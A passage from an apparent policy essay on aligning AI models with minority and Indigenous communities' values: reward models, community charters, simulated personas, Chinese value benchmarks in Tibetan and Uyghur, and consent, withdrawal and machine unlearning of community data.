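The main constraint is speakers' time. South Sámi has at most about 500 speakers, and each would have to judge 52,000 pairs to match the 26 million used to train the reward model that Apertus used. In practice, a builder would adapt an existing model, which takes far fewer pairs. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) saves effort by dropping the pairs on which minority and global preferences agree. Even so, 10,000 comparisons at a minute each would take about 167 hours, and the people qualified to make them are often the few teachers and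 translators whom other employers also want to hire.

That paper also uses "minority" to mean a country's point of view. By that standard, a reward model for Norway would serve a minority even if Norway's majority outvoted the Sámi, as in the example above. A state could therefore adopt a method designed for pluralism and use it to distinguish its views from those of other countries, but not to represent the different groups within its borders.

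The system also needs a way to determine when to use the minority's reward. It could go by the language of the question, but many members no longer speak the community's language. It could ask users who they are, but some would rather not tell a government chatbot. The separate reward also would not reflect the preference of the one in ten minority raters who chose A.

Fitting the reward to each user from a handful of that user's choices would help that tenth rater, but it would give the community no say as a group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between these two aims and asks researchers to state whose preferences define success. A builder that advertises a model as "aligned with Sámi values" should be able to say which Sámi people judged the model's answers, and how many.

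A charter written by the community needs less labour. A dozen people could draft one over several meetings, and a clause against filming burials would give answer B however few raters the community has. Some evidence suggests that public drafting does not make a model perform worse. In 2023 the American company Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had helped to write. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model performed as well as the company's own version or better.

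But the drafters depend on how the judge interprets their words. If Qwen applies a clause about respecting elders, it will rely on what those words usually mean in its training text, which is mostly in Chinese and English. The drafters would need to add worked examples and have speakers of the community's language check a sample of the scores. They should also ask members which constitution they would prefer for themselves and which should govern AI for the whole population, as *Beyond Preferences* (2026) did with 51 people who compared a pair of AI constitutions. The two choices may differ, because a devout family may want strict answers at home but not for all their relatives.

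### Speaking as a member of the community

A user can ask almost any chatbot to answer as a Sámi herder or a Māori grandmother. Some companies sell simulated people of this kind as a substitute for surveys, and a ministry might be tempted to consult these simulations instead of visiting the communities.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested four models from 2023 against 3,200 people in the United States. For 16 identities, they compared the answers a model gave in the role of a group member with answers from actual members and from outsiders imagining what a member would say, such as sighted people answering as someone with impaired vision. On questions about what it is like to belong to the group, the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons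 for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 explained its views on immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it mentioned that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. Authors rarely state their identity when they write about ordinary things, so text that names a group is often by someone outside it. The highest score, 23 of 24, was for White people, so the problem is not confined to minorities. None of the 16 identities was Indigenous, but the proposed cause should apply strongly to peoples whose written record comes largely from missionaries, officials and anthropologists.

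The problem persists in newer models. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' simulated answers. On the international questions, the models predicted individuals' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a simple table of the usual answers from people of the same age, sex, education and country. The more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

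Models also make the members of a group too similar. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which AI stand-ins varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of 164 measures. Together, the two errors produce a caricature in which a simulated group differs too much from other groups and its members differ too little from each other. Minorities have long complained that outsiders see them in roughly this way.

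A builder should therefore not present a simulated member's answer as evidence of what a community thinks, even with a council's approval, because approval would not make the answer accurate. But a community could authorise a character, such as a guide in its own museum whose lines its members have approved. Reporting in the third person that many Sámi herders oppose a wind farm needs no permission, since journalists do it every day. The Swiss charter gets this mostly right by forbidding Apertus to claim human experiences. However, the team generated candidate answers to the controversial questions by prompting other models to adopt ready-made personas as well as one based on the charter. Qwen's scoring would have filtered out some caricatures, but only those it detected.

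### Serving members on their own terms

Hawaiʻi's public schools must teach Hawaiian culture, and 22 of them run immersion programmes in the language. For *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues surveyed 15 educators from schools with such programmes and interviewed four. Fourteen of the 15 said it was very or extremely hard to find culturally relevant computer-science materials in Hawaiian, and 12 said they would use an AI tool made for immersion teaching.

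One educator got good results only after telling the model to answer from an Indigenous Hawaiian way of knowing. She thought this should be the default whenever a teacher asks for a lesson in Hawaiian, and found it odd for a model to combine the language with a Western perspective. Another educator had seen ChatGPT describe colonisation favourably. A third worried about AI misinterpreting the culture and then "becoming some kind of authority over it".

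The first educator's request is in tension with the third's worry. A model that gives a Hawaiian perspective without being asked is more useful to a busy teacher, but building one requires choosing what that perspective is. One interviewee, who teaches in a rural town on Maui, uses the town's own stories, which he learns from his wife, who grew up there. A default perspective for all of Hawaiʻi would probably leave them out.

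The study is good evidence of what these teachers need, but it doesn't give a builder a mandate to set the values a model expresses for Native Hawaiians. Many of those surveyed were Native Hawaiian, but one of the four interviewees described herself as neither Hawaiian nor local, and two others were long-term residents. The teachers' complaints are credible because they use these tools at work. But a builder that based a "Hawaiian" default on such interviews would be relying partly on outsiders' ideas of Hawaiian values, which is the error Wang and colleagues found in models.

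Serving members on their own terms therefore requires permission from both individuals and the community. Individual users can choose whether to use the tool and can turn off its defaults. The community should agree, through whatever institution it trusts on such matters, before a builder presents a default as the community's own. Without that agreement, a builder can still make the answers more accurate, credit sources and let teachers adjust the answers, as long as it doesn't claim the result is authentic.

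A builder can do some of this without retraining the model. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a moderation tool for Bangladesh. A Bengali user had written that people who wanted the army out of "the hills" did not know how little they knew. GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or culturally insensitive in the post. An expert from an ethnic minority objected that this assessment ignored what Indigenous communities in the Chittagong Hill Tracts had lived through. When the tool looked up material supplied by communities before answering, its answers were less shallow. A community can correct this material in an afternoon, but would have to wait for the next round of tuning to change the model.

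### Teaching national values in the community's language

States have long taught their laws and ideals in the languages their citizens read, and a Romansh version of the Swiss constitution wrongs nobody. China is the hard case because its rules go beyond this and the affected communities cannot safely object.

Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), a set of test questions based on a national security standard for generative AI, lists eight ways to violate values. They include promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, which most states restrict, but also inciting separatism and subverting state power. *CHILLGuard* (2026) classifies incitement to overthrow the socialist system as a violation of core socialist values.

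Developers have since carried such tests into minority languages. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 24,663 items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. About a third comes from minority sources such as language exams, folklore and traditional medicine, which is an improvement on tests made only by translation. But 57 per cent consists of translated Chinese benchmarks, and the part on "value alignment" comes from CHiSafetyBench. Experts in each language corrected the translations line by line for fidelity to the original, so they could improve the wording but not change which answer counts as right.

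In Tibetan, the 14 models tested averaged 50 out of 100 on the safety questions, which include the value test, and 32 on knowledge of the minority's culture and language. In Mongolian, they averaged 48 and 20. The two parts use different kinds of question, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, a developer who tunes a model to do well on this benchmark will teach it, in Tibetan, what the state counts as acceptable.

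The same thing happens in training. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TFD*, describe the data behind Sun-Shine, a family of Tibetan models. For the preference data, they adapted two existing collections, a Chinese one on values and an American one on helpful and harmless answers, which gave about 49,000 Tibetan items. They adjusted the wording to Tibetan grammar and expression, and call the resulting models "culturally aligned". But the judgements about which answer is better came with the original collections, so others had set the values in this data before Tibetan speakers worked on its language.

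Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, show how state categories can affect a model's account of a people. They asked two models about nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hani, whom Thais know as the Akha. GPT-5.1 reduced a cross-border people to a minority of one nation in 10.1 per cent of its English answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 62.6 per cent of its Chinese answers. Missing knowledge does not seem to explain this. When a model correctly confirmed a cross-border tie in a yes-or-no question, its longer answers scored hardly any higher (8.50 points out of 12, against 8.35 when it got the fact wrong). Fourteen answers, all from DeepSeek, gave official language about minority policy instead of the cultural content requested.

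GPT-5.1 also did worse in Chinese than in English, so Chinese censorship is not the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues point out that China officially classifies all nine peoples as national minorities, so Chinese text already contains a label for them. The study did not include the peoples' own languages.

A phrase like "core socialist values" combines three kinds of rule that need different treatment. A rule against helping someone build a bomb applies to everyone and needs no community's approval. A rule against separatist content can stop Tibetans from reading about their own history in their own language, especially if a nervous developer blocks more than the law requires. A rule that makes a model present state doctrine as what Tibetans believe is the worst of the three, because it misrepresents Tibetans as well as censoring them. Users can notice a refusal and look elsewhere, but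 a child doing homework may mistake a fluent Tibetan answer for the view of her own people.

Consent can't solve this problem, but Tibetans may not be better off with no model at all. A woman who reads only Tibetan can still use good medical advice from a model that won't discuss the Dalai Lama. A developer working under such rules could limit the damage by building tools that express few opinions, such as translators, by making the model's refusals explicit, and by attributing official positions to the government. Developers who can choose their market could also decline to tune a model on the state's view of the community.

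Democracies can make a milder version of the same mistake. If Apertus recommends gradual change to a Romansh campaigner in Romansh, it passes on a Swiss value that she never agreed to. The mistake is milder because she can read the charter, criticise it in the newspaper, vote, and use another model. Those freedoms give her much of the protection that consent would otherwise have to provide.

### Does a community have to authorise a model of its values?

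The argument for requiring authorisation is that answering on a community's behalf is a use of authority, which an outsider has only if the community grants it. A model that does this gives members and strangers answers about what is proper there thousands of times a day, often to children. The argument is weakest where it moves from describing values to exercising authority. An anthropologist needs nobody's permission to write that a people forbids filming at burials. A model is more like a school catechism when its builder sets the answer as a default and presents it as the community's own voice. The argument therefore applies to models that claim to represent a community, but not to description alone.

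#### Communities disagree inside

Evidence from Hawaiʻi supports this objection. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 educators on Oʻahu. The educators saw a maths problem about picking pineapples that a chatbot had written for children in Honolulu. Most found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some saw no bias in it. The groups also disagreed about who should run a tool for checking AI answers. One favoured the state's education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third wanted each school to decide.

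Where community members are divided, authorisation should cover a range of answers. A builder may doubt that "the community" can authorise anything if teachers on one island cannot agree about a pineapple, but without authorisation the builder would settle the disagreement itself, in favour of whichever side its engineers happened to hear from. On burials, the model could say that most families forbid filming, that some allow it, and that a guest should ask. That answer would satisfy more of the minority raters than either A or B. It also suits people who don't want a machine to share their values. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants rated the importance of a model sharing their values at 54 out of 100 on average, with a wide spread.

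#### Tuning freezes a living culture

Several educators in Zhao and colleagues' workshops complained that AI already portrays Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. A generated picture of a modern classroom looked to them like the 1980s, and a model first drew *hukilau*, a traditional way of fishing, as an old-fashioned line drawing. A charter written by respected elders could make this worse by turning one generation's customs into rules that a model repeats for years. Young people who want to change a custom would then have to contest the model's rules as well as their grandparents' views.

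This is a good reason to limit how long an authorisation lasts, but a weaker reason to do without one, because a model that nobody in the community has tuned also reflects particular periods, through old books and tourist websites. The Swiss charter has a version number and a date, and its drafters expect to revise it. A community could likewise approve a charter for three years and require the builder to return with new examples from younger speakers. Looking up community material when a question is asked, as the Bangladeshi tool does, keeps answers even more current.

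#### Citizens share one public sphere

Citizens of one country have to argue about the same laws and history, which is harder if each group's model gives a different account of them. A community's values can also be applied to people outside it. If the Bangladeshi tool follows the minority expert, a Bengali citizen who had no part in writing the minority's standard may get a warning for a political opinion about the army.

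*Position* (2026), which argues against aligning AI with whatever people prefer, suggests a common floor of constraints with wide room for pluralism above it. In a national model, the floor would contain established facts and everyone's basic rights, and no community could opt out of it. For example, a council could not have the model tell women that they may not vote. Above the floor, the community's standard would govern questions about its own ceremonies, teaching and manners. On questions that divide the country, such as wind farms on grazing land, the model should present each side's case and attribute it to that side.

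The floor has to consist of facts, though, and a majority will often mistake its own account for fact. ChatGPT told the Oʻahu educators that Captain Cook was at first welcomed in Hawaiʻi and that tensions grew later. It left out the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians, and his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating such omissions as mere differences of perspective. Including the missing events in the answers all citizens receive, in English as well as Hawaiian, does more for a shared public sphere than giving Hawaiians a separate version. No community needs to authorise that correction, but community members are often the ones who notice it is needed.

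## Refusing and withdrawing after a model is trained

A community that dislikes a model's answers can ask for corrections, but it may instead want its material out of the model. Suppose a people lets a ministry train the national model on 200 recorded stories, and two years later a newly elected council wants them removed. That request is a *withdrawal* because it comes after training, whereas a *refusal* comes before training, while the builder can still leave the recordings out. The council could also make an *objection to a particular use*. The stories would then stay in the model, but the ministry could not, for example, let the police use it to transcribe telephone calls in the people's language.

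A builder can honor a refusal by not copying the files, and it can act on most objections as long as the model runs on its own servers. Withdrawal is much harder because a trained model contains no separate file of the 200 stories to delete.

### What a refusal keeps out

Refusal works best when the builder trains a model from scratch. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and deliberately gave them no Acehnese, Wolof or Yoruba text. The largest model scored between 0.1 and 1.5 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Adding 100 copies of the test sentences and their translations to the training data made almost no difference. A people that wants to keep a model from writing its language can therefore come close, at least with models of this size.

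Many states start from someone else's model, though, and it may already have been trained on the community's language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined the training text of models that developers generally present as English-only. Even when less than 1 per cent of a large collection was in other languages, it included hundreds of millions of tokens in them. The more text the collection contained in a language, the better the model performed in it. A ministry can therefore honour a community's refusal in all the data it collects and still release a model that writes some of the language. It cannot undo the original developer's training, but it can test a base model in the language before choosing it and tell the community the results.

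A model can also gain some ability in a language from training on other languages. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment Through Contrastive Image-Caption Tuning* (2025) used picture captions to teach a model which sentences in several languages mean the same thing. The model also improved in languages missing from its training, though less than in those it could already handle. The experiment did not include Kven, but Kven is so close to Finnish that a model trained on Finnish could probably interpret much of it. If Kven speakers kept their own text out, the model would mainly lack the words and spellings that distinguish Kven from Finnish, and it might answer them in something close to Finnish.

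If a community refuses to supply text in its language, a model can still learn about the community from other people's accounts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed all Persian text about certain subjects before training a model further in Persian. The model had learned about those subjects in English but could retrieve very little of that knowledge in Persian. If a people withholds its own texts, a model may similarly learn about them only from what missionaries, officials and tourists wrote in English or Spanish.

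### Deleting files and retraining

The easiest response to a withdrawal is to delete the recordings before the next training run. Norway's newspapers agreed to only this much. Their opt-out applies only to future training, and ending the contract leaves released models in place. Apertus's opt-outs also did not cover owners who blocked crawlers after the team had assembled its data. Deleting recordings before the next run is still useful because builders replace their models often. But people may keep using the old model for South Sámi, since its knowledge of the language will not go out of date as its news will.

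Retraining means building the current model again without the recordings. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) calls this the strongest possible remedy but typically impractical. The regional training of Latam-GPT cost about $360,000, so CENIA could perhaps repeat it for one serious complaint but not for every family that changed its mind. Retraining would also not remove whatever Llama had already learned.

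A builder can prepare for withdrawals by using a community's material to train a detachable add-on, a small set of extra weights that adapts the main model. If the community withdraws, the builder can delete the add-on. This works only if the main model was not trained on the same material.

### How well machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning is a group of methods meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The builder usually trains the model a little more on the material it should forget, teaching it to avoid the right answers or to say "I don't know". Training on other examples helps it keep the rest of its knowledge. The council would therefore have to let the builder keep using the stories to make the model forget them.

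Skow and colleagues measure how much of a fact remains after unlearning by comparing the likelihood of the right answer in the model before unlearning, in the same model afterwards, and in a model that never saw the fact.

access left = (after − never) / (before − never)

Researchers applied three unlearning methods to models that had learned facts in one language, then tested the models in 174 combinations of language and script. If the likelihood of a fact is 0.90 before unlearning, 0.30 after, and 0.10 for a model that never saw the fact, the access left is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 25 per cent.

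| Method | Removed in the language used for unlearning | Share of other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

GradDiff looks best, but on average it pushed answers in other languages below the level of a model that had never seen the facts, which can indicate damage as well as forgetting. Unlearning in every language at once did more harm to the model's other knowledge and to its writing in several languages.

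A model can still give an unlearned fact when the question is written in a different script. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters, the likelihood of one right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. This would matter for Inuktitut, which people write in both syllabics and Latin letters.

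Forgetting has also spread unevenly between languages in other experiments. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, tested ten languages and found that forgetting stayed mostly in the language where they applied it, with some spread between pairs such as English and French. Similarity in sentence structure was the best predictor of this spread. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting can pass between two languages more easily in one direction than in the other.

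Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models invented facts in one language and then tried to remove them using English. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points on Turkish questions, but one that had learned them in Chinese lost essentially none of its 82. The methods had mostly hidden the forgotten facts rather than erased them. The researchers compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning to find the direction in which it had shifted. Reversing that shift while the model answered questions recovered about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in one model and 90 per cent in another.

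Further training can also bring hidden knowledge back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resists this better than standard methods but falls short of retraining. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which covers 398 public models that had undergone unlearning, warns against relying on a single audit. Training a model to do well on the paper's measure of hidden knowledge improved its audit score, but attacks then recovered more of the knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) explains that a model may also be able to infer an erased fact from related facts it keeps.

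Much of this research uses invented facts that researchers have just taught the model. Stories learned in pre-training, which may also appear elsewhere in quotations and summaries, would probably be harder to remove. Unlearning could still help the council if the model stays on the ministry's servers, where users cannot inspect or retrain it, but the ministry should not tell the council that the stories are gone.

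A community might instead want a model to stop using its language entirely. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove one of seven languages at a time from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adjusting individual neurons worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi. Removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic this way also significantly damaged one or more of the other languages, perhaps because the languages share parts of the model. A second method did less damage, but it blocks a language without removing it. It recognises the language from the model's internal activity and replaces the answer with "Your query is not valid."

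### Blocks, licences and open weights

Blocking outputs is suitable when a community objects to a particular use. Within a day, a ministry can stop its chatbot from reciting a ceremonial song, and it can undo the block if the song's guardians change their minds. But the filter needs a description of what to block, and a description of secret knowledge may itself be sensitive. Blocking a whole language would also prevent its speakers from using the chatbot in that language.

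None of this helps much once the builder has published the weights. Skow and colleagues point out that blocks and filters offer limited protection when users can access the model's internals, since they can run the model without the filter. The ministry can take the model off its website, but it cannot find every copy. It can also publish a version that has undergone unlearning, but people who have the old one can keep using it. Anyone with both versions could compare them and perhaps learn what the community wanted hidden.

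Other developers will also have built on the model. Latxa, the Basque model, and Latam-GPT were both built on Llama models, and neither would change if Meta removed all Basque and Quechua text from its next Llama.

Licence terms can bind known companies that still need the builder's permission. But some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant permission that the builder cannot withdraw from anyone who follows the terms. A stricter licence, such as the Kaitiakitanga licence, still depends on companies respecting it, and Wiechetek and colleagues doubt that large companies that have already ignored copyright will.

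Open weights give communities more independence. A language academy, for example, can download the model, improve it and keep running it after the ministry loses interest. But a community that consents to an open release gives up any effective way to withdraw.

### The case for saying no

Little can be undone after a model is trained, so the decision before training matters most. Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a linguist from the Ayuujk (or Mixe) people of Oaxaca in southern Mexico, defends communities' right to make that decision. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) summarises her arguments from a lecture and a newspaper column. She argues that a language lives because people argue, think and dream in it, and need it at school, in hospital and in court. She says states encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for health care or justice. She calls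 this "glottowashing", a colleague's term for appearing to accommodate linguistic diversity without doing so.

Aguilar Gil does not oppose AI in Indigenous languages in principle. She writes that nobody would dispute including these languages if digital technology were a collective good with free and fair access. Her concern is whether "we repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system". Marco Martínez, another Ayuujk activist, sees no point in a language being in an AI system "if the code does not belong to us". Aguilar Gil also asks whether AI is necessary at all, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes, and says communities should answer that themselves.

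These arguments support a community's right to refuse more strongly than they support refusing. Translation software owned by a foreign company can still help a patient understand a doctor, and Aguilar Gil does not settle how activists can avoid a purism that paralyses them. But a people has the right to keep its archive out of a useful model even if that choice is unwise, just as a patient may turn down an operation that would help her. The comparison with a patient is weaker for text that its writers have published and want to license.

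Other activists in Mexico have taken different positions. In March 2025, 47 people working with more than 20 Indigenous languages met in Mexico City without seeking a common position, according to Global Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (2025). They proposed search engines, voice assistants and translators, among other things, so that communities would not have to depend on large companies. One participant, Verónica Aguilar, thought AI might be good for the languages but objected to the values it would pass on, because it learns from the last century's "very folkloric" accounts of Indigenous people.

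Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026) reports that fifteen speakers of Mayan languages who met in Chiapas in May 2026 wanted more time. They put understanding AI ahead of training people to use it for their languages, and they defended the freedom to pause. A pause does a community little harm if builders wait, but they may not. Update Me's *Desarrollan inteligencia artificial para comprender lenguas indígenas de México* (2026) reports that companies announced in November 2026 that they were already training a model on Indigenous languages spoken in Mexico and expected first results in about a year.

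For some Indigenous people, the greater danger is being left out. *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud* (Saldaña and Méndez, 2026) reports on Moisés Hilario López, a Mixtec engineer who addressed Mexico's Congress in his own language and proposed living digital archives and AI trained on elders' voices. A right to refuse therefore has to let the Ayuujk refuse without preventing the Mixtec from taking part.

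### When outsiders fill the gap

If a community refuses, outsiders may still build a model for its language from whatever text they can find. The captions experiment also added Quechua, which was missing from the original model's training, using captions alone. The researchers suggest that a newspaper with captioned photographs could be used to add other languages. Such techniques can help communities that want language tools, but they also let a developer build a weak system without the speakers' help.

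People then publish the output of weak systems. Volunteers told MIT Technology Review that 40 to 60 per cent of articles in four African-language Wikipedias were uncorrected machine translations (*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*). The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of Inuktitut Wikipedia pages longer than several sentences contained text made this way. Wiechetek and colleagues cite a survey of 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages of the far north, only seven of which had native speakers among their authors. Later models can learn from these pages.

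This pollution is the main practical argument against refusing, since good text from speakers might have produced a better model. The argument is weak for the smallest languages. In 2024, the smallest collection that Wiechetek and colleagues knew to have produced a usable large language model was 2.7 billion words of Icelandic, more than a thousand times what exists in South Sámi. Newer methods that borrow from larger languages need less, but South Sámi speakers could still hand over all their text and get an unreliable model. A community probably loses the most by refusing when there is enough text for a good model and the community controls much of it.

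Speakers can also fight pollution without supplying data. They can press builders not to offer a language until speakers have tested the output, and ask websites to limit unchecked translation. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia's editors have restricted some contributors who were paid to translate with AI, after finding swapped sources and unsourced sentences in their articles.

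### Is consent that cannot be withdrawn still consent?

Consent can probably be valid without being revocable, so a community may be able to consent to an open release. People make other valid choices that they cannot reverse, such as donating a kidney. A patient who leaves a drug trial can stop taking the drug but does not normally expect researchers to discard published results. Her consent was valid if she knew beforehand what she could not take back.

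Training is also a single act that ends. But the ministry continues to run the model and could stop at any time, so a community that withdraws consent can require it to stop. If the ministry has published the weights, it cannot stop other people from using them. Because the ministry caused this problem, that inability excuses it only if the community agreed to open release knowing that it was permanent. A builder should therefore ask for permission to publish the weights separately from permission to train.

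An open release binds a community's future councils as well as its current one, so the community has good reason to prefer terms that expire, even if it trusts the current ministry.

### Remedies that do not depend on deletion

Since deletion is unreliable, a community may get more from terms that let it influence a model after training.

| Remedy | What the community can do after training | Main weakness |
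|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Stop the model from moving to the next stage, such as from speakers' tests to use in schools | If the last stage is open release, nobody can reverse it |
| Custody of the weights | Switch the model off or refuse a user | Servers and staff cost money every year, and one leaked copy ends the control |
| Time-limited licence | Let permission lapse or negotiate better terms | The builder may have trained a new model on the old one's answers |
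| Shared benefits | Receive money, tools or jobs while the model is in use | The community is paid for a use that it cannot stop |

Custody gives a community the most power, and it matters most for restricted knowledge. Shared benefits give the least power, but they still work after an open release, when the other three have little effect. They are fair compensation for ordinary text that speakers were willing to share, but poor compensation for the exposure of a secret. A time-limited licence should also cover models trained on the first model's answers. Otherwise, the builder could let the licence lapse and keep most of what the first model learned.

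The ministry could keep the 200 stories out of its open model and train a separate add-on on them, to run on a server that the people's own institution controls. Permission could expire after three years unless the council then in office renewed it. Speakers would test the add-on before schools used it, and the ministry would pay for the server.

The ministry could fairly object that a clinic cannot rely on a translator that might disappear every three years. A notice period would help. The ministry could also build the clinic's translator from official documents and from medical conversations recorded with lasting permission, so that withdrawing the stories would not affect patients.
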